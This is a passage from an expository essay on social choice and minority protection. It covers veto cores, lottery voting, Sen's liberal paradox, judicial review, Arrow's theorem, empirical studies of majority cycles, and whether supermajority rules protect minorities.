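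Their approval-weighted veto core combines the two. Only agents who don't consent to an option can help block it. A group of them succeeds if its size, divided by the number of agents who do consent, is more than 1 minus the share of the list that everyone in the group prefers to that option. An option is therefore easier to block when fewer agents consent to it.

Suppose the agents in the 100-agent example consent to any option that gives them at least 5 units of utility. Only the 55 agents in group A consent to x. The 15 agents in group C prefer three quarters of the list to x, and 15/55 is about 0.27, which is more than 0.25. Group C can therefore block x by itself, which it couldn't do under Moulin's rule. Group C can't block y, because 85 agents consent to it. Group A blocks z and s, so y is again the only option left.

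If s agents out of n object and everyone else consents, the objectors can rule out a share s/(n − s) of the options. Ten agents in 100 can rule out 11% of them, only slightly more than under Moulin's rule, while 50 can rule out everything. Doubling every agent's blocking power instead would also let half the agents rule out everything, but it would let ten rule out 20%. This does not contradict Moulin's limit, because the group may end up permitting nothing, which is acceptable for a review board but not for a group that has to choose something.

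Dong and colleagues tested these rules on five datasets:

| Dataset | Cases | What the agents judge |
|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | Four AI-written answers to an ethical question |
| Synthetic | 600 | Five options, with artificial preferences |
| Political | 9 | Candidates in real elections |
| Kidney exchange | 60 | Which patients should have priority |
| Moral Machine | 60 | Policies for self-driving cars |

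In 50 of the CoVal cases and 37 of the kidney cases, majority consent alone permitted an option that a minority could have blocked under Moulin's standard. Conversely, in all nine political cases, a veto core without the approval weighting permitted a candidate whom fewer than half the voters accepted. In the median case, the least popular candidate it permitted had the consent of only 4% of voters.

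The approval-weighted rule made neither mistake, as Dong and colleagues had already proved, so the useful finding is how often the other rules fail on plausible preferences. But the approval-weighted rule handled the remaining reason for blocking badly. In most of the 175 CoVal cases in which everybody accepted at least one answer, it also permitted answers that some people rejected. Dong and colleagues fix this by adding a stage of pairwise majority comparisons. They assume throughout that agents report their views truthfully, although an agent could gain blocking power by withholding consent from options it can tolerate.

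### Choice by lottery

All these rules can leave a small enough minority with no power. Drawing one ballot at random and following it, which Amar (1984) called lottery voting, gives every agent some power. In the 100-agent example, x has a 55% chance of winning, y has 30% and s has 15%. Option z can't win because no agent ranks it first.

Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, uses this lottery to argue that political equality does not require majority rule. The lottery gives agents equal power, and an option with more support still has a better chance of winning. Saunders accepts that majority rule is fair and satisfies more people when majorities shift from one issue to the next. The case for a lottery is strongest when a persistent minority would otherwise lose every vote, the stakes are fairly low and none of the options is terrible.

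A minority may still be unlucky, since a group with 15% of the votes would lose ten draws in a row about one time in five. Saunders replies that it would at least have a real chance in each vote, and could improve that chance by persuading others. The larger side also has a reason to keep arguing, because every extra vote improves its chance too, whereas under majority rule a side with 60% gains nothing from reaching 75%.

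A more serious worry is that lotteries reward extremism, because a group that might win everything has less reason to accept a compromise. Saunders suggests a minimum level of support, such as 10%, before an option can win, and hopes that people will vote more responsibly when any ballot could decide the outcome. That hope may be misplaced if a faction has strong support and dislikes everyone else. A losing side could also keep proposing the same policy until it got lucky, so Saunders would bar challenges to each decision for a period.

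Another drawback in the 100-agent example is that every agent would rather have y for certain than take part in the lottery. An agent in group A can expect 7.9 units from the lottery but would get 8 from y. An agent in B can expect 3.75 but would get 10, and an agent in C can expect 2.7 but would get 4.

Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, designed a lottery that lets agents reach such compromises. An agent can promise to approve an option if enough others approve it too. The group works out which promises take effect and then draws a ballot at random. The winner is whichever option approved on that ballot has the most approvals overall. If all 100 agents promise to approve y, and otherwise approve only their own favourites, y wins whichever ballot the group draws. If C refuses, it keeps its 15% chance of getting s.

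Heitzig and Simmons compared this lottery with other methods in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions. They scored each voter's satisfaction from 0% for the voter's worst option to 100% for the best. Average satisfaction was about 67% under most of the majoritarian methods, 61% under the lottery and 57% when the group drew one ballot at random. A majority of the simulated voters usually preferred the majoritarian results.

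Heitzig and Simmons argue that the average loss of welfare from switching to the lottery is small compared with the inequality that majority rule causes. In more than three quarters of cases, the gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter under a majoritarian method was at least seven times that loss. But this compares the loss with the whole gap, not with the part the lottery would close. They sensibly recommend lotteries mainly for frequent, everyday decisions, where luck can even out over time.

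### Mill's harm principle

An unjust option with any chance in a lottery will sometimes win, so Saunders would let courts remove options before the vote if they violate rights. Many people want the same protection under majority rule, because some matters seem like ones the group shouldn't decide.

Mill tried to define which matters a majority should not control. According to the harm principle in *On Liberty*, society may use force or social pressure against someone only to prevent harm to others. People may argue with or avoid someone whose conduct they consider foolish or immoral, but they may not compel that person to change, even for the person's own good. Mill did not extend this protection to children or to societies he considered backward.

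The principle changes which preferences count. Suppose the earlier measure, which gave 99 agents one unit of utility each and took 90 from the hundredth, was a ban on that agent's religion. Mill would ignore the 99 units if they came only from disapproval. He thought other people's offence at a religion was not comparable to a believer's attachment to it, just as a thief's wish to take a purse is not comparable to the owner's wish to keep it.

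The harm principle is hard to apply because nearly everything people do affects somebody else. A man who drinks away his wages harms his family. Mill answered that society may punish him for failing to support them, but not for the drinking itself, and that it may punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. This answer helps when someone has a definite duty to a definite person, but less when small risks are spread over many people, as when unvaccinated people pass on a disease. Agents who accept the harm principle can still disagree about what counts as harm, so the group needs a way to settle such disagreements.

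### Sen's liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) found a problem that arises even when everyone agrees about which matters are private. He assumed only a very weak form of liberty, in which at least two agents each have one private choice, meaning a pair of options between which the group always follows that agent's preference. For example, whether you sleep on your back or your belly should be up to you, even if most of the community cares which you do.

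Sen's example has two agents, a prude and a lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than expose the lewd to its influence. The lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get more enjoyment from the thought of the prude having to read it.

| Agent | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
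| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Whether the lewd reads the book or nobody does is the lewd's business, so the group must prefer the lewd reading it to nobody reading it. Whether the prude reads it or nobody does is the prude's business, so the group must prefer nobody reading it to the prude reading it. But both agents prefer the prude reading it to the lewd reading it, so by the Pareto property the group must too. The group's preferences form a cycle, so any choice violates either someone's liberty or a unanimous preference.

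The proof for other cases is similar. Suppose agent 1 has the right to decide between x and y, and agent 2 has the right to decide between z and w. Let agent 1 rank the options w, x, y, z from best to worst, let agent 2 rank them y, z, w, x, and let everyone else share one of these rankings. Agent 1's right makes the group prefer x to y, and agent 2's right makes it prefer z to w. Everyone prefers y to z and w to x, so the group does too. The group's preferences therefore form a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z, z to w and w to x. If the two pairs share one option, the cycle has three options, as with the book. If both agents have the right to decide between the same two options, their rights conflict whenever they disagree.

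The paradox does not depend on majority rule, because its proof does not involve counting votes. The proof shows that if the group must always have a best option, no decision rule can simultaneously accept every possible profile of preferences, always have the Pareto property and give even two agents one private choice each.

### Ways out of the paradox

One response is to limit the Pareto property. Both agents prefer the prude reading the book to the lewd reading it, but only because each cares about what the other reads. Sen later suggested that people who respect each other's liberty may not want such preferences to count. A follower of Mill could also use the Pareto property to choose a code of rights and let individuals act within that code even when everyone would prefer another result. This seems right for the book, but it means the Pareto property no longer holds in every case.

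Another response is to let agents waive their rights. Allan Gibbard pointed out in 1974 that if the prude refuses to read the book, the lewd will read it, which is the outcome the prude likes least. A sensible prude would therefore waive the right and read it. *Rights and Consent* (Ju 2004) considers weaker rights, which an agent can exercise only with some degree of social consent. Such rights are easier to reconcile with the Pareto property, but they protect less. If an agent needs the consent of many others to exercise a right, it again depends on their approval, which the right was supposed to prevent.

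The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that Sen had described rights in the wrong way. On Nozick's account, rights let each person settle certain facts rather than rank outcomes for the group, and the group chooses only among the options that remain. The lewd and the prude each decide whether to read the book themselves, so the lewd reads it and the prude doesn't. There is no cycle because the group doesn't have to rank the results.

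This is the most natural account of how rights work in practice, but it still conflicts with the Pareto property, since both agents would have preferred the prude to read the book. They could agree to this in a contract, but Sen objected that enforcing it would mean checking that the prude was really reading and the lewd wasn't, which would itself intrude on their liberty.

According to the science site Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has shown that the paradox can still arise even if the theory allows for people who understand the same events differently. But the paradox is less threatening than it first appears, because it does not arise if agents care only about their own private choices. If they also care about other people's private choices, a liberal can accept that liberty will sometimes produce a result that nobody likes best.

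### Courts and legislatures

A group that adopts a list of rights must also decide who should enforce them. In the United States, courts can refuse to apply a law that they think violates a constitutional right. Dworkin and Waldron disagreed about whether courts should have this power.

Dworkin described rights as trumps in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). If someone has a right to do something, the government can't justify stopping them just by showing that this would make people better off overall. One reason he gave is that votes and sums of utility include preferences about how other people should live or what they should receive. If many people want a racial minority to have less, counting those preferences makes the minority's share depend on other people's contempt for it. Rights protect individuals from decisions that such preferences have probably shaped.

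In *Freedom's Law* (1996), Dworkin defined democracy as government that treats all citizens with equal concern and respect, and argued that a majority has no moral authority unless that condition holds. He concluded that a court does not harm democracy when it strikes down a law that really denies some citizens equal standing. He accepted that a mistaken ruling does harm democracy, but no more than a similar mistake by a legislature.

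Waldron replied in *The Core of the Case against Judicial Review* (2006) that people disagree reasonably and in good faith about what rights there are. Free speech, abortion and religious exemptions divide people who take rights seriously. Someone has to settle these disputes, and he argued that citizens have a more equal say when elected legislators do it. Even if a court reaches the right answer, citizens lose something when a few unelected judges impose it on them. Judges also disagree with one another and decide by majority vote, so a 5–4 decision still lets a majority of nine judges determine what rights people have.

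A common argument for courts is that a majority should not be the judge in its own case. Waldron answers that this applies to any institution with the final word, including a supreme court that rules on the extent of its own powers. He also thinks that people who lose a vote about rights have not necessarily suffered tyranny. For example, men and women may be on both sides of a vote about women's rights. The danger of tyranny is greatest when the losers are also the people whose rights are in question.

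Waldron's argument is strong for societies that meet his conditions. He assumes that the legislature works well and is elected by all adults, and that most people care about minority rights. He allows that courts may have a special role when widespread prejudice prevents a minority from getting a fair hearing. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it seems, because his argument may not cover the persistent minorities who most need protection.

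Even there, courts help only if judges are less prejudiced than legislators, and sometimes they aren't. The United States Supreme Court ruled in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) that Black Americans could not be citizens, but in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) it ruled that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. A right also needs officials who will enforce it, and the free Black residents of Tocqueville's Pennsylvania lacked them.

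In Canada, courts can strike down laws that violate rights, but a legislature can keep such a law in force for renewable periods of five years by declaring that it applies notwithstanding certain rights in the constitution. This compromise meets much of Waldron's objection, since elected representatives can make the final decision, but it gives less security to a minority that fears them. In 2019, Quebec used the power to shield a law that bars teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work.

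## Whether the outcome reflects the voters or the rule

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker argued that voting can't reveal a "will of the people", because the result depends on the voting rule as well as on what people want. The 100-agent example shows how much the rule can matter.

### Four rules and one set of preferences

| Rule | Winner | Reason |
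|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | x | 55 agents prefer x to every other option |
| Two thirds needed to replace s | y | 85 agents prefer y to s, but only 55 prefer x to s |
| Unanimity needed to replace s | s | 15 agents prefer s to every other option |
| Borda count | y | y has the most points |

Under the two-thirds rule, y and z both have enough votes to replace s, and the group chooses y because 85 agents prefer it to z.

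Under the Borda count with four options, an agent gives 3 points to its favourite, 2 to the next, 1 to the third and none to the last.

| Option | Points from A (55) | Points from B (30) | Points from C (15) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 165 | 0 | 0 | 165 |
| y | 110 | 90 | 15 | 215 |
| z | 55 | 60 | 30 | 145 |
| s | 0 | 30 | 45 | 75 |

An option's total is also the number of votes it would get if it faced each of the others in turn. Option y would get 45 votes against x, 85 against z and 85 against s, which makes 215. The political theorist Gerry Mackie describes in *Democracy Defended* how Condorcet and Borda disagreed about such cases. Condorcet would choose x because it beats every other option head to head, while Borda would choose y because it gets the most votes across all the contests.

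If z and s were not on the list, x would win the Borda count by 55 points to 45. Including z and s helps y because each agent in group B ranks them between y and x, and so gives y three more points than x, while each agent in group A gives x only one more point than y. A supporter of the Borda count can treat these gaps as a sign of how strongly agents care, which is correct in this example, but the gaps also depend on which options somebody put on the list.

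None of the four rules selects z, so the agents' preferences do limit the result. Whether x, y or s wins depends on the rule.

### Choosing the order of votes

Sometimes the result depends on whoever chairs the meeting. In Condorcet's three-agent example, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. Suppose the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third. If x faces y first, x wins and then loses to z. If y faces z first, x wins in the end, and if z faces x first, y does. The option that enters last always wins, so a chair who knows the agents' preferences can choose any of the three. As Mackie points out, the agents may not notice the cycle, because the group never holds the vote that would reveal it.

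Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this power can be almost unlimited. In his model, the options are points in a space with at least two dimensions, such as the tax rate and military spending. Each agent likes a point less the further it is from the agent's favourite. If every point would lose a majority vote to some other point, a chair can lead the group from any point to any other through a series of majority votes. The group can even end up at a point that every agent likes less than the one where it started.

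A point can usually survive every vote only if the agents' favourite points are balanced around it in opposite directions. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) consider such a balance highly unlikely in large national elections.

A division of money shows how such a series of votes works. Three agents are sharing 100 units, and each cares only about its own share:

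| Division | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agents who prefer it to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| First proposal | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Second proposal | 99 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 3 |

After two majority votes, agent 1 has nearly everything. This works only if agent 2 does not expect the second proposal, since otherwise it would vote against the first. The chair must also be able to end the voting there, because agents 2 and 3 would pass a third proposal. McKelvey's theorem likewise assumes that agents vote sincerely on each proposal without looking ahead, so it probably overstates what a chair can do with experienced legislators.

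### Arrow's theorem

A better rule might seem to be the answer, but Arrow proved that no rule based only on rankings can meet all of the following conditions when there are at least three options:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule produces a complete and transitive group ranking from every possible profile.
- **Pareto property:** the group follows any unanimous preference.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the agents rank those two.
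- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no agent whose preferences the group always follows, whatever the others want.

One proof shows that any rule that meets the first three conditions must have a dictator. A set of agents is decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the set does. The set of all agents is decisive by the Pareto property. The proof then shows that some smaller set is decisive too, and repeating this step leaves a single decisive agent, who is the dictator.

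The proof begins by showing that a set of agents with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose the group prefers x to y whenever everyone in a set D does and everyone else prefers y to x. Let the agents in D prefer x to y and y to z, and let everyone else prefer y to both x and z. The group prefers x to y by assumption and y to z by the Pareto property, so by transitivity it prefers x to z. This holds however the agents outside D rank x against z. By independence, the group therefore prefers x to z whenever everyone in D does. Similar arguments cover every other pair, so D is decisive.

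Now take any decisive set with at least two members, divide it into two parts, D₁ and D₂, and give the agents these rankings:

| Agents | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | x | y | z |
| D₂ | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

All the agents in D₁ and D₂ prefer y to z, so the group does too. If the group also prefers x to z, then D₁ is decisive, because everyone else prefers z to x. If it does not, the group ranks z at least as high as x, so by transitivity it prefers y to x. Only D₂ prefers y to x, so D₂ is decisive. In both cases a smaller set is decisive, and repeating the division eventually leaves one agent, who is a dictator.

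The rankings in this table produce Condorcet's cycle. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes recent proofs that Arrow's theorem generalises Condorcet's paradox in an exact sense.

Every familiar rule fails at least one of the conditions. Pairwise majority voting doesn't produce a transitive ranking when there is a cycle, and the Borda count violates independence. A two-thirds rule treats two options as tied unless two thirds of the agents support one of them. Dasgupta and Maskin note that this rule always satisfies the Pareto property and independence but isn't transitive. In the 100-agent example, it ranks y above s but ties x with both.

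Adding up utilities avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses more information than rankings contain. Mackie blames the theorem's restriction to rankings on economists' refusal to compare people's welfare, which he calls a "noncomparabilist dogma". Anyone who accepts rough comparisons of welfare therefore has less reason to be troubled by the theorem.

### When a false vote pays

Suppose a rule picks exactly one winner from every profile of rankings, and at least three options can win. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that, unless the rule is a dictatorship, in at least one profile an agent can get a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking.

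In the three-agent cycle, for example, if x faces y first and the winner faces z, honest voting leads to z, which agent 1 likes least. But if agent 1 votes for y over its favourite, x, in the first round, y beats x and then z, so agent 1 gets its second choice instead of its third.

False votes can also backfire. Under the Borda count, if 26 members of group A falsely rank s second and y last, y falls from 215 points to 163, and x wins with 165. But if all 55 members do this, s rises to 185 points and wins, which is the worst result for group A.

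The theorem shows that in at least one profile an agent can gain by voting falsely, but not how common such profiles are. It also assumes that agents can have any ranking. Moulin proved in 1980 that if preferences are single-peaked, no agent can gain by lying under a rule that picks the middle agent's favourite.

### Riker against Mackie

Riker used these theorems to attack what he called populism, the view that voting shows what the people want. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, finds two arguments in Riker's book. The first is that different rules can produce different results from the same preferences, and nobody can identify the true result without first choosing a rule. The second is that even when everyone accepts the rule, an observer can't tell whether a result comes from sincere votes or from insincere votes and a manipulated agenda. In a passage quoted in *Riker and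 the Mathematician's Fallacy*, Riker wrote that "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones".

Riker still supported elections, because they let people remove bad officials. Mackie objected that if results are arbitrary, voters might remove officials however well they behave. Dowding replied that "arbitrary" does not mean random here, and that elections deter misconduct as long as bad officials are more likely to lose than good ones. This is a fair defence of elections, but it gives up part of Riker's argument, because if bad officials are more likely to lose, the results carry some information about what voters think.

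Mackie cared about the dispute partly because, when he was a graduate student, an acquaintance told him that Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be meaningless and that China therefore needed a paternalistic dictatorship. Arrow's theorem does not support that conclusion, since dictatorship violates one of its conditions.

Mackie's main reply to Riker disputes his evidence, which is also the main line of reply in general, according to Ingham (2013). Riker claimed to have found cycles in American history, including one in the House of Representatives in 1846 over the Wilmot Proviso, a proposal to ban slavery in territory acquired from Mexico. Members had not ranked the options, so Riker had to infer how they would have voted on pairs that never came to a vote. Mackie re-examined Riker's cases and argued that the evidence did not show cycles. Dowding finds Mackie's theoretical arguments less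 convincing, but calls Mackie's book a powerful indictment of how scholars repeated poorly supported empirical claims.

The theoretical disagreement is mostly about independence. Mackie denies that a rational rule has to satisfy it, while Dowding argues that it is needed to interpret and predict results. Dowding also reports Mackie as arguing that manipulation never occurs. That is too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with Mackie's own observation that many voters in plurality elections abandon candidates who are likely to lose.

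### How often majorities cycle

If every ranking is equally likely, three agents choosing among three options produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 5.6%. The figure rises to about 8.8% in very large groups, and it is higher with more options. Real elections produce far fewer cycles.

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, used ranked ballots to count how many elections lacked a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes:

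| Type of election | Number | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, ranked-choice | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian state and mayoral | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 |

The online polls are much smaller than the public elections. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Some of the others probably have no Condorcet winner because of a tie rather than a cycle.

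One of the two American exceptions was a 2021 Minneapolis council election with about 10,000 voters. In head-to-head comparisons, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. Worlobah won under the city's instant-runoff rule. If eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had ranked them the other way round, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić's method for handling cycles elects Arab, while three older methods with the same purpose elect Worlobah.

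Barbaro and Kurella studied 253 national elections in 59 countries. They used surveys in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and converted the ratings into rankings. They found one cycle, in Peru's presidential election of 2011, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, five formed a cycle.

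They explain this by voters ranking parties mostly by ideology. People gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on a left–right scale, so few ranked a centrist party last. In the 2017 Dutch election, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties that did best in pairwise comparisons. Too few of the rest shared the particular ranking needed to produce a cycle.

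This is strong evidence that cycles are rare in national elections. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, where Riker looked for many of his examples, because legislators can keep proposing amendments instead of choosing among a handful of parties as voters do.

Cycles and ties may also be more common outside politics. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a Condorcet winner in 86% of the sets of rankings in a varied collection that included sports results, but in only 37% of the sets of city rankings.

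### Whether discussion prevents cycles

Discussion might make cycles less likely by helping people see a choice in the same terms. Suppose a group is choosing among coal, natural gas and wind power. If the members learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between, they may all see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. Their preferences can then be single-peaked even if they disagree about which source is best.

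List, Luskin and colleagues tested this idea with nine deliberative polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people read balanced briefing materials and spend a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Before and after the discussion, they measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on the same left-to-right order of the options.

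| Public attention to the issue beforehand | Number of issues | Average change in the share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +14.1 percentage points |
| Moderate | 3 | +11.6 percentage points |
| High | 3 | −0.6 percentage points |

The largest increase, from 51.5% to 80.3%, was on whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. On the ten issues with enough data, the share rose by an average of 14.7 points among participants who knew the most at the end and by 5.2 points among the others, which suggests that learning contributed to the increase. Growing agreement does not explain it, since participants' first choices became more alike on only four of the 13 issues.

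Riker had suggested that discussion could prevent cycles, but expected this only on minor issues. Discussion had no average effect on the three most prominent issues, which included the future of the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic. This partly supports Riker. List and colleagues answer that many important issues get little public attention, and that people may already have discussed the prominent ones enough.

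Every issue already had an option that no majority opposed before the discussion, so the study does not show that discussion removed any actual cycles. On eight of the 13 issues, the majority's preferred option changed after the discussion. A defender of populism would therefore still have to say whether the will of the people is what people want before or after they discuss an issue.

### When rules disagree without a cycle

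Different rules could produce different winners even if cycles never happened. Kurrild-Klitgaard's *Empirical social choice* treats cycles, dependence on the voting method and manipulation as separate parts of Riker's research programme. Mackie's evidence about cycles answers only part of that programme.

In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, three reasonable rules gave three different winners, even though there was no cycle in the majority preferences. Kurt Wright would have won under plurality voting, Bob Kiss won under the instant-runoff rule that the city used, and Andy Montroll would have beaten each of the other candidates in a pairwise majority vote.

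How often this happens depends on which rules are compared. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, 93.4% of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners, so the choice between those two rules seldom mattered. Actual election results differed from the pairwise majority much more often. The Condorcet winner came first in 79% of presidential elections and was the largest party in only 61% of parliamentary elections under proportional representation. The survey suggests that Vicente Fox won Mexico's presidency in 2000 although a majority would have preferred each of his main rivals to him.

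Riker's claim that the rule can determine the result is therefore proven, and no count of elections can refute it. His claim that results are often meaningless does not follow. In the 100-agent example, x wins under simple majority because 55 agents prefer it to every other option, and y wins the Borda count because it has the highest average place in the agents' rankings. Both results reflect facts about the voters, but neither winner is what the group wants in some further sense that would show the other rule to be mistaken.

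The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that cycles can protect minorities, a view that McGann later developed. In the division of money, agent 2 ends up with nothing, but it can offer agent 3 an equal split and form a new majority. Members of a majority who know that others could leave it have a reason to treat the losers better. This protection works only if majorities can change. The two Blues don't get it, because the three Reds have no reason to leave one another.

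## Whether requiring more votes protects minorities

If minorities are safer when majorities can break up, then requiring more votes may leave minorities worse off, because it makes decisions harder to overturn. Wicksell, Buchanan and Calhoun instead favoured higher thresholds as a protection for minorities, because an agent could then block decisions that would harm it. But the power to block decisions doesn't help an agent that existing arrangements already harm.

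### When doing nothing is also a decision

Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argued that no group can give all its members a right to refuse whatever they don't consent to. Suppose smoke from a factory reaches a nearby house, and the group must either ban the smoke or allow it. The factory owner doesn't consent to a ban, and the family in the house doesn't consent to the smoke. If both had this right, the group could neither ban the smoke nor allow it.

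The unanimity rule avoids this contradiction by counting only objections to change. The owner can therefore block the ban even though the family objects to the smoke. Rae quotes Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom's remark that "government inaction is as much a choice of policy as government action". He adds that a right to block change would let someone keep a twenty-seventh fur coat while a neighbour's sick child went hungry.

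In the 100-agent example, a unanimity rule keeps s in force, which is the worst result for all 55 agents in group A, who never agreed to s. An AI system that acted only when everyone agreed would leave them in the same position.

A defender of unanimity can answer that harming people is worse than failing to help them, so a group should be slower to act than to do nothing. This answer suits the coat example better than the smoke example, because in the latter the factory is harming the family and the group's laws allow it.

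Rae also doubted that many policies would harm nobody. If a policy has an independent 1% chance of harming each of 1,000 citizens, the chance that it harms none of them is about one in 23,000. The group could still get everyone's consent by compensating the people harmed, but it would have to identify them and agree on the amount.

Lowering the threshold slightly below unanimity makes agreement easier but gives up universal consent. Rae sees no difference in kind between majority rule and a rule that requires every vote but one, since both allow somebody to be overruled. The difference in degree can still matter a great deal to a minority.

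The political theorist Jack Lively proposed judging a rule by how many agents' votes contribute to the result. Hyland's *Majority Rule* points out that under a 75% threshold, 26% of the voters can decide the outcome by blocking a change that the other 74% want. The threshold seems to do well on Lively's test only when a change passes, because at least three quarters of the voters must then have supported it.

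### McGann's argument for majority rule

McGann's claim is stronger than Rae's. He argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any rule that requires more votes, because it makes a bad result easiest to overturn.

One of his examples has eight voters. Three have their favourite outcome at point a, three at point b and two at point c. The points form a triangle, and each voter prefers outcomes closer to its favourite.

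| Votes needed | Groups that can change the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any two groups | No outcome is safe |
| 6 | The groups at a and b | Any outcome on the line between a and b is safe |
| 7 | Only all three groups together | Any outcome inside the triangle is safe |

When a change needs five votes, the pair at c has as much bargaining power as either larger group, because any two groups can form a majority. When it needs six, the groups at a and b can act without c, but c and one other group have only five votes, so the pair loses its influence. When it needs seven, every group has a veto. This protects the pair if the status quo is close to c, but if the status quo is on the far side of the triangle, either larger group can block the changes the pair wants.

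McGann also proves a general result about an agent that doesn't yet know its own preferences or the status quo. Requiring more votes never improves the worst outcome that the agent could not join with others to overturn, and can make it worse, because any coalition large enough to overturn an outcome under a high threshold is also large enough under a lower one.

Suppose three agents are dividing 100 units, and the first starts with all of them. Under majority rule, the other two can vote to take 50 each. If the vote must be unanimous, the first agent can veto that split and keep everything.

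In the earlier division of money, which started at 34, 33 and 33 units, requiring unanimity would have kept the shares nearly equal. Majority rule gives a loser the chance to recover but doesn't prevent the loss. McGann follows Rawls in assuming that an agent choosing a rule without knowing its position should care most about the worst case. An agent that expected the status quo to be fair and cared less about the worst case could reasonably prefer unanimity.

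McGann replies that nobody can know what the status quo will be over the lifetime of a constitution. A high threshold protects the text of a law, but the law's effects can change as courts reinterpret it or technology develops. Computers, for example, changed the effects of privacy laws without any vote. This reply works well for rules meant to last for generations, but less well when a group knows what will happen if it rejects a proposal.

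Thresholds also protect only minorities large enough to block a change. In the 100-agent example, a three-quarters rule gives a veto to group B but not to group C. C's 15 agents could block a change by themselves only if it needed at least 86 votes.

### Blocking a change that one would like

A minority with a veto may defend a status quo that it would like to replace. *Viable Alternatives to the Status Quo* (Laing and Slotznick, 1987) studied this problem in a laboratory with a five-person committee. The committee made six separate decisions under a four-fifths rule, so any two members could block a change. The researchers varied the status quo and found that it had important effects on the outcomes. According to McGann, the experiment confirmed that blocking minorities sometimes reject improvements because they fear what will follow.

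The figures here are invented, but they show how this can happen when each reform needs four votes:

| Member | Status quo | First reform | Second reform | Third reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Each of the other three | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

All five members prefer the first reform to the status quo. But once it passed, member 2 would join members 3, 4 and 5 to pass the second reform, and member 1 would then join the same three to pass the third. Members 1 and 2 would end up worse off than under the status quo, so they may block the first reform. If they trusted each other to resist the later reforms, they could safely accept the first.

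A minority can also use a veto to get something it wants. Brian Barry called this the "offensive veto" and argued that it can prevent worthwhile projects. Madison had already warned in *The Federalist 58* that a minority with such power might use it "to extort unreasonable indulgences".

In the 100-agent example, each agent in group B gains 5 units from the move from s to y. Under unanimity, any of them could still refuse to vote for y until the others paid them. The last agent to agree is in the best position to hold out. If 14 of the agents in group C have already accepted 8.5 units each, the agents in A and B have 471 units of gains left. The fifteenth agent in C loses only 6 units under y but could demand nearly all 471. If several agents make such demands at once, the deal will probably collapse.

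Bargaining can also make unanimity work better. Charroin and Vanberg (2024), in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, simulated committees whose members trade votes across proposals. Simple majority gives the highest expected total payoff if members vote sincerely, without trading, and expect equal gains and losses, but unanimity does better when members trade votes across enough proposals. A committee gets this benefit only if its members make deals instead of holding out for better terms.

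### Majorities that shift

McGann's argument works only if an outvoted minority can find new allies. Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, suggested that shifting alliances may also help keep the political system stable, because losers can hope to win later.

Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, proves that a majority cycle rules out permanent losers, meaning agents that disagree with the majority about every pair of options. If such an agent existed, the majority's ranking would be the reverse of the agent's. Since the agent's ranking is transitive, the majority's would be too, so there couldn't be a cycle.

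A group can have no permanent losers even without a cycle, so this protection can matter even though cycles are rare in national elections. Suppose three agents have different favourites and all rank the same fourth option second. That option beats each favourite by two votes to one, and each agent is on the winning side in two of the three contests.

Minorities on different issues can also join forces. Suppose 60% of agents oppose a dam and 60% oppose a school. If opinions on the two projects are unrelated, 36% oppose both, 16% want both and 48% want only one. A coalition to build both can start with the 16% and recruit agents who want one project more than they dislike the other. To reach a majority, it needs about 71% of the agents who want only one project.

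If the same 60% oppose both projects, the other 40% have nobody to trade with. The two Blues, facing three Reds, are in this position on every issue, so each is a permanent loser in Miller's sense.

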